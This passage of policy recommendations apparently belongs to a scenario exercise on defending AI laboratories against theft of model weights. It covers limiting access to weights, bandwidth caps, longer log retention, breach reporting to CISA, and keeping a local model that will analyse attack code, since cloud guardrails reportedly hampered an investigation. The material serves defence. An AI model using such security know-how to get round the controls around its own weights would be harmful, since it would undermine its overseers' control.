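- **Access to the weights.** RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and cutting the number of people who can reach them. It also suggests physical limits on the bandwidth between those systems and the outside world.
- **Longer records.** In the invented case, one more day would have cost the laboratory part of the evidence.
- **A duty to report.** Lohn suggests that CISA may be able to order AI developers to report breaches, as another US agency has imposed security rules on pipelines and railways. He also wants the NSA's and CISA's information-sharing offices to have enough stable staff to exchange warnings with laboratories.
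- **AI tools for investigators.** Guardrails hampered Hugging Face's investigation, so a laboratory should test in advance whether its chosen model will analyse attack code, and keep one that can run on its own machines.
- **Values for B and C.** Ministers should write down what they think each response would gain and what a mistake would cost, and have someone outside the investigation keep the document. If they later want to change a figure, they should record why.
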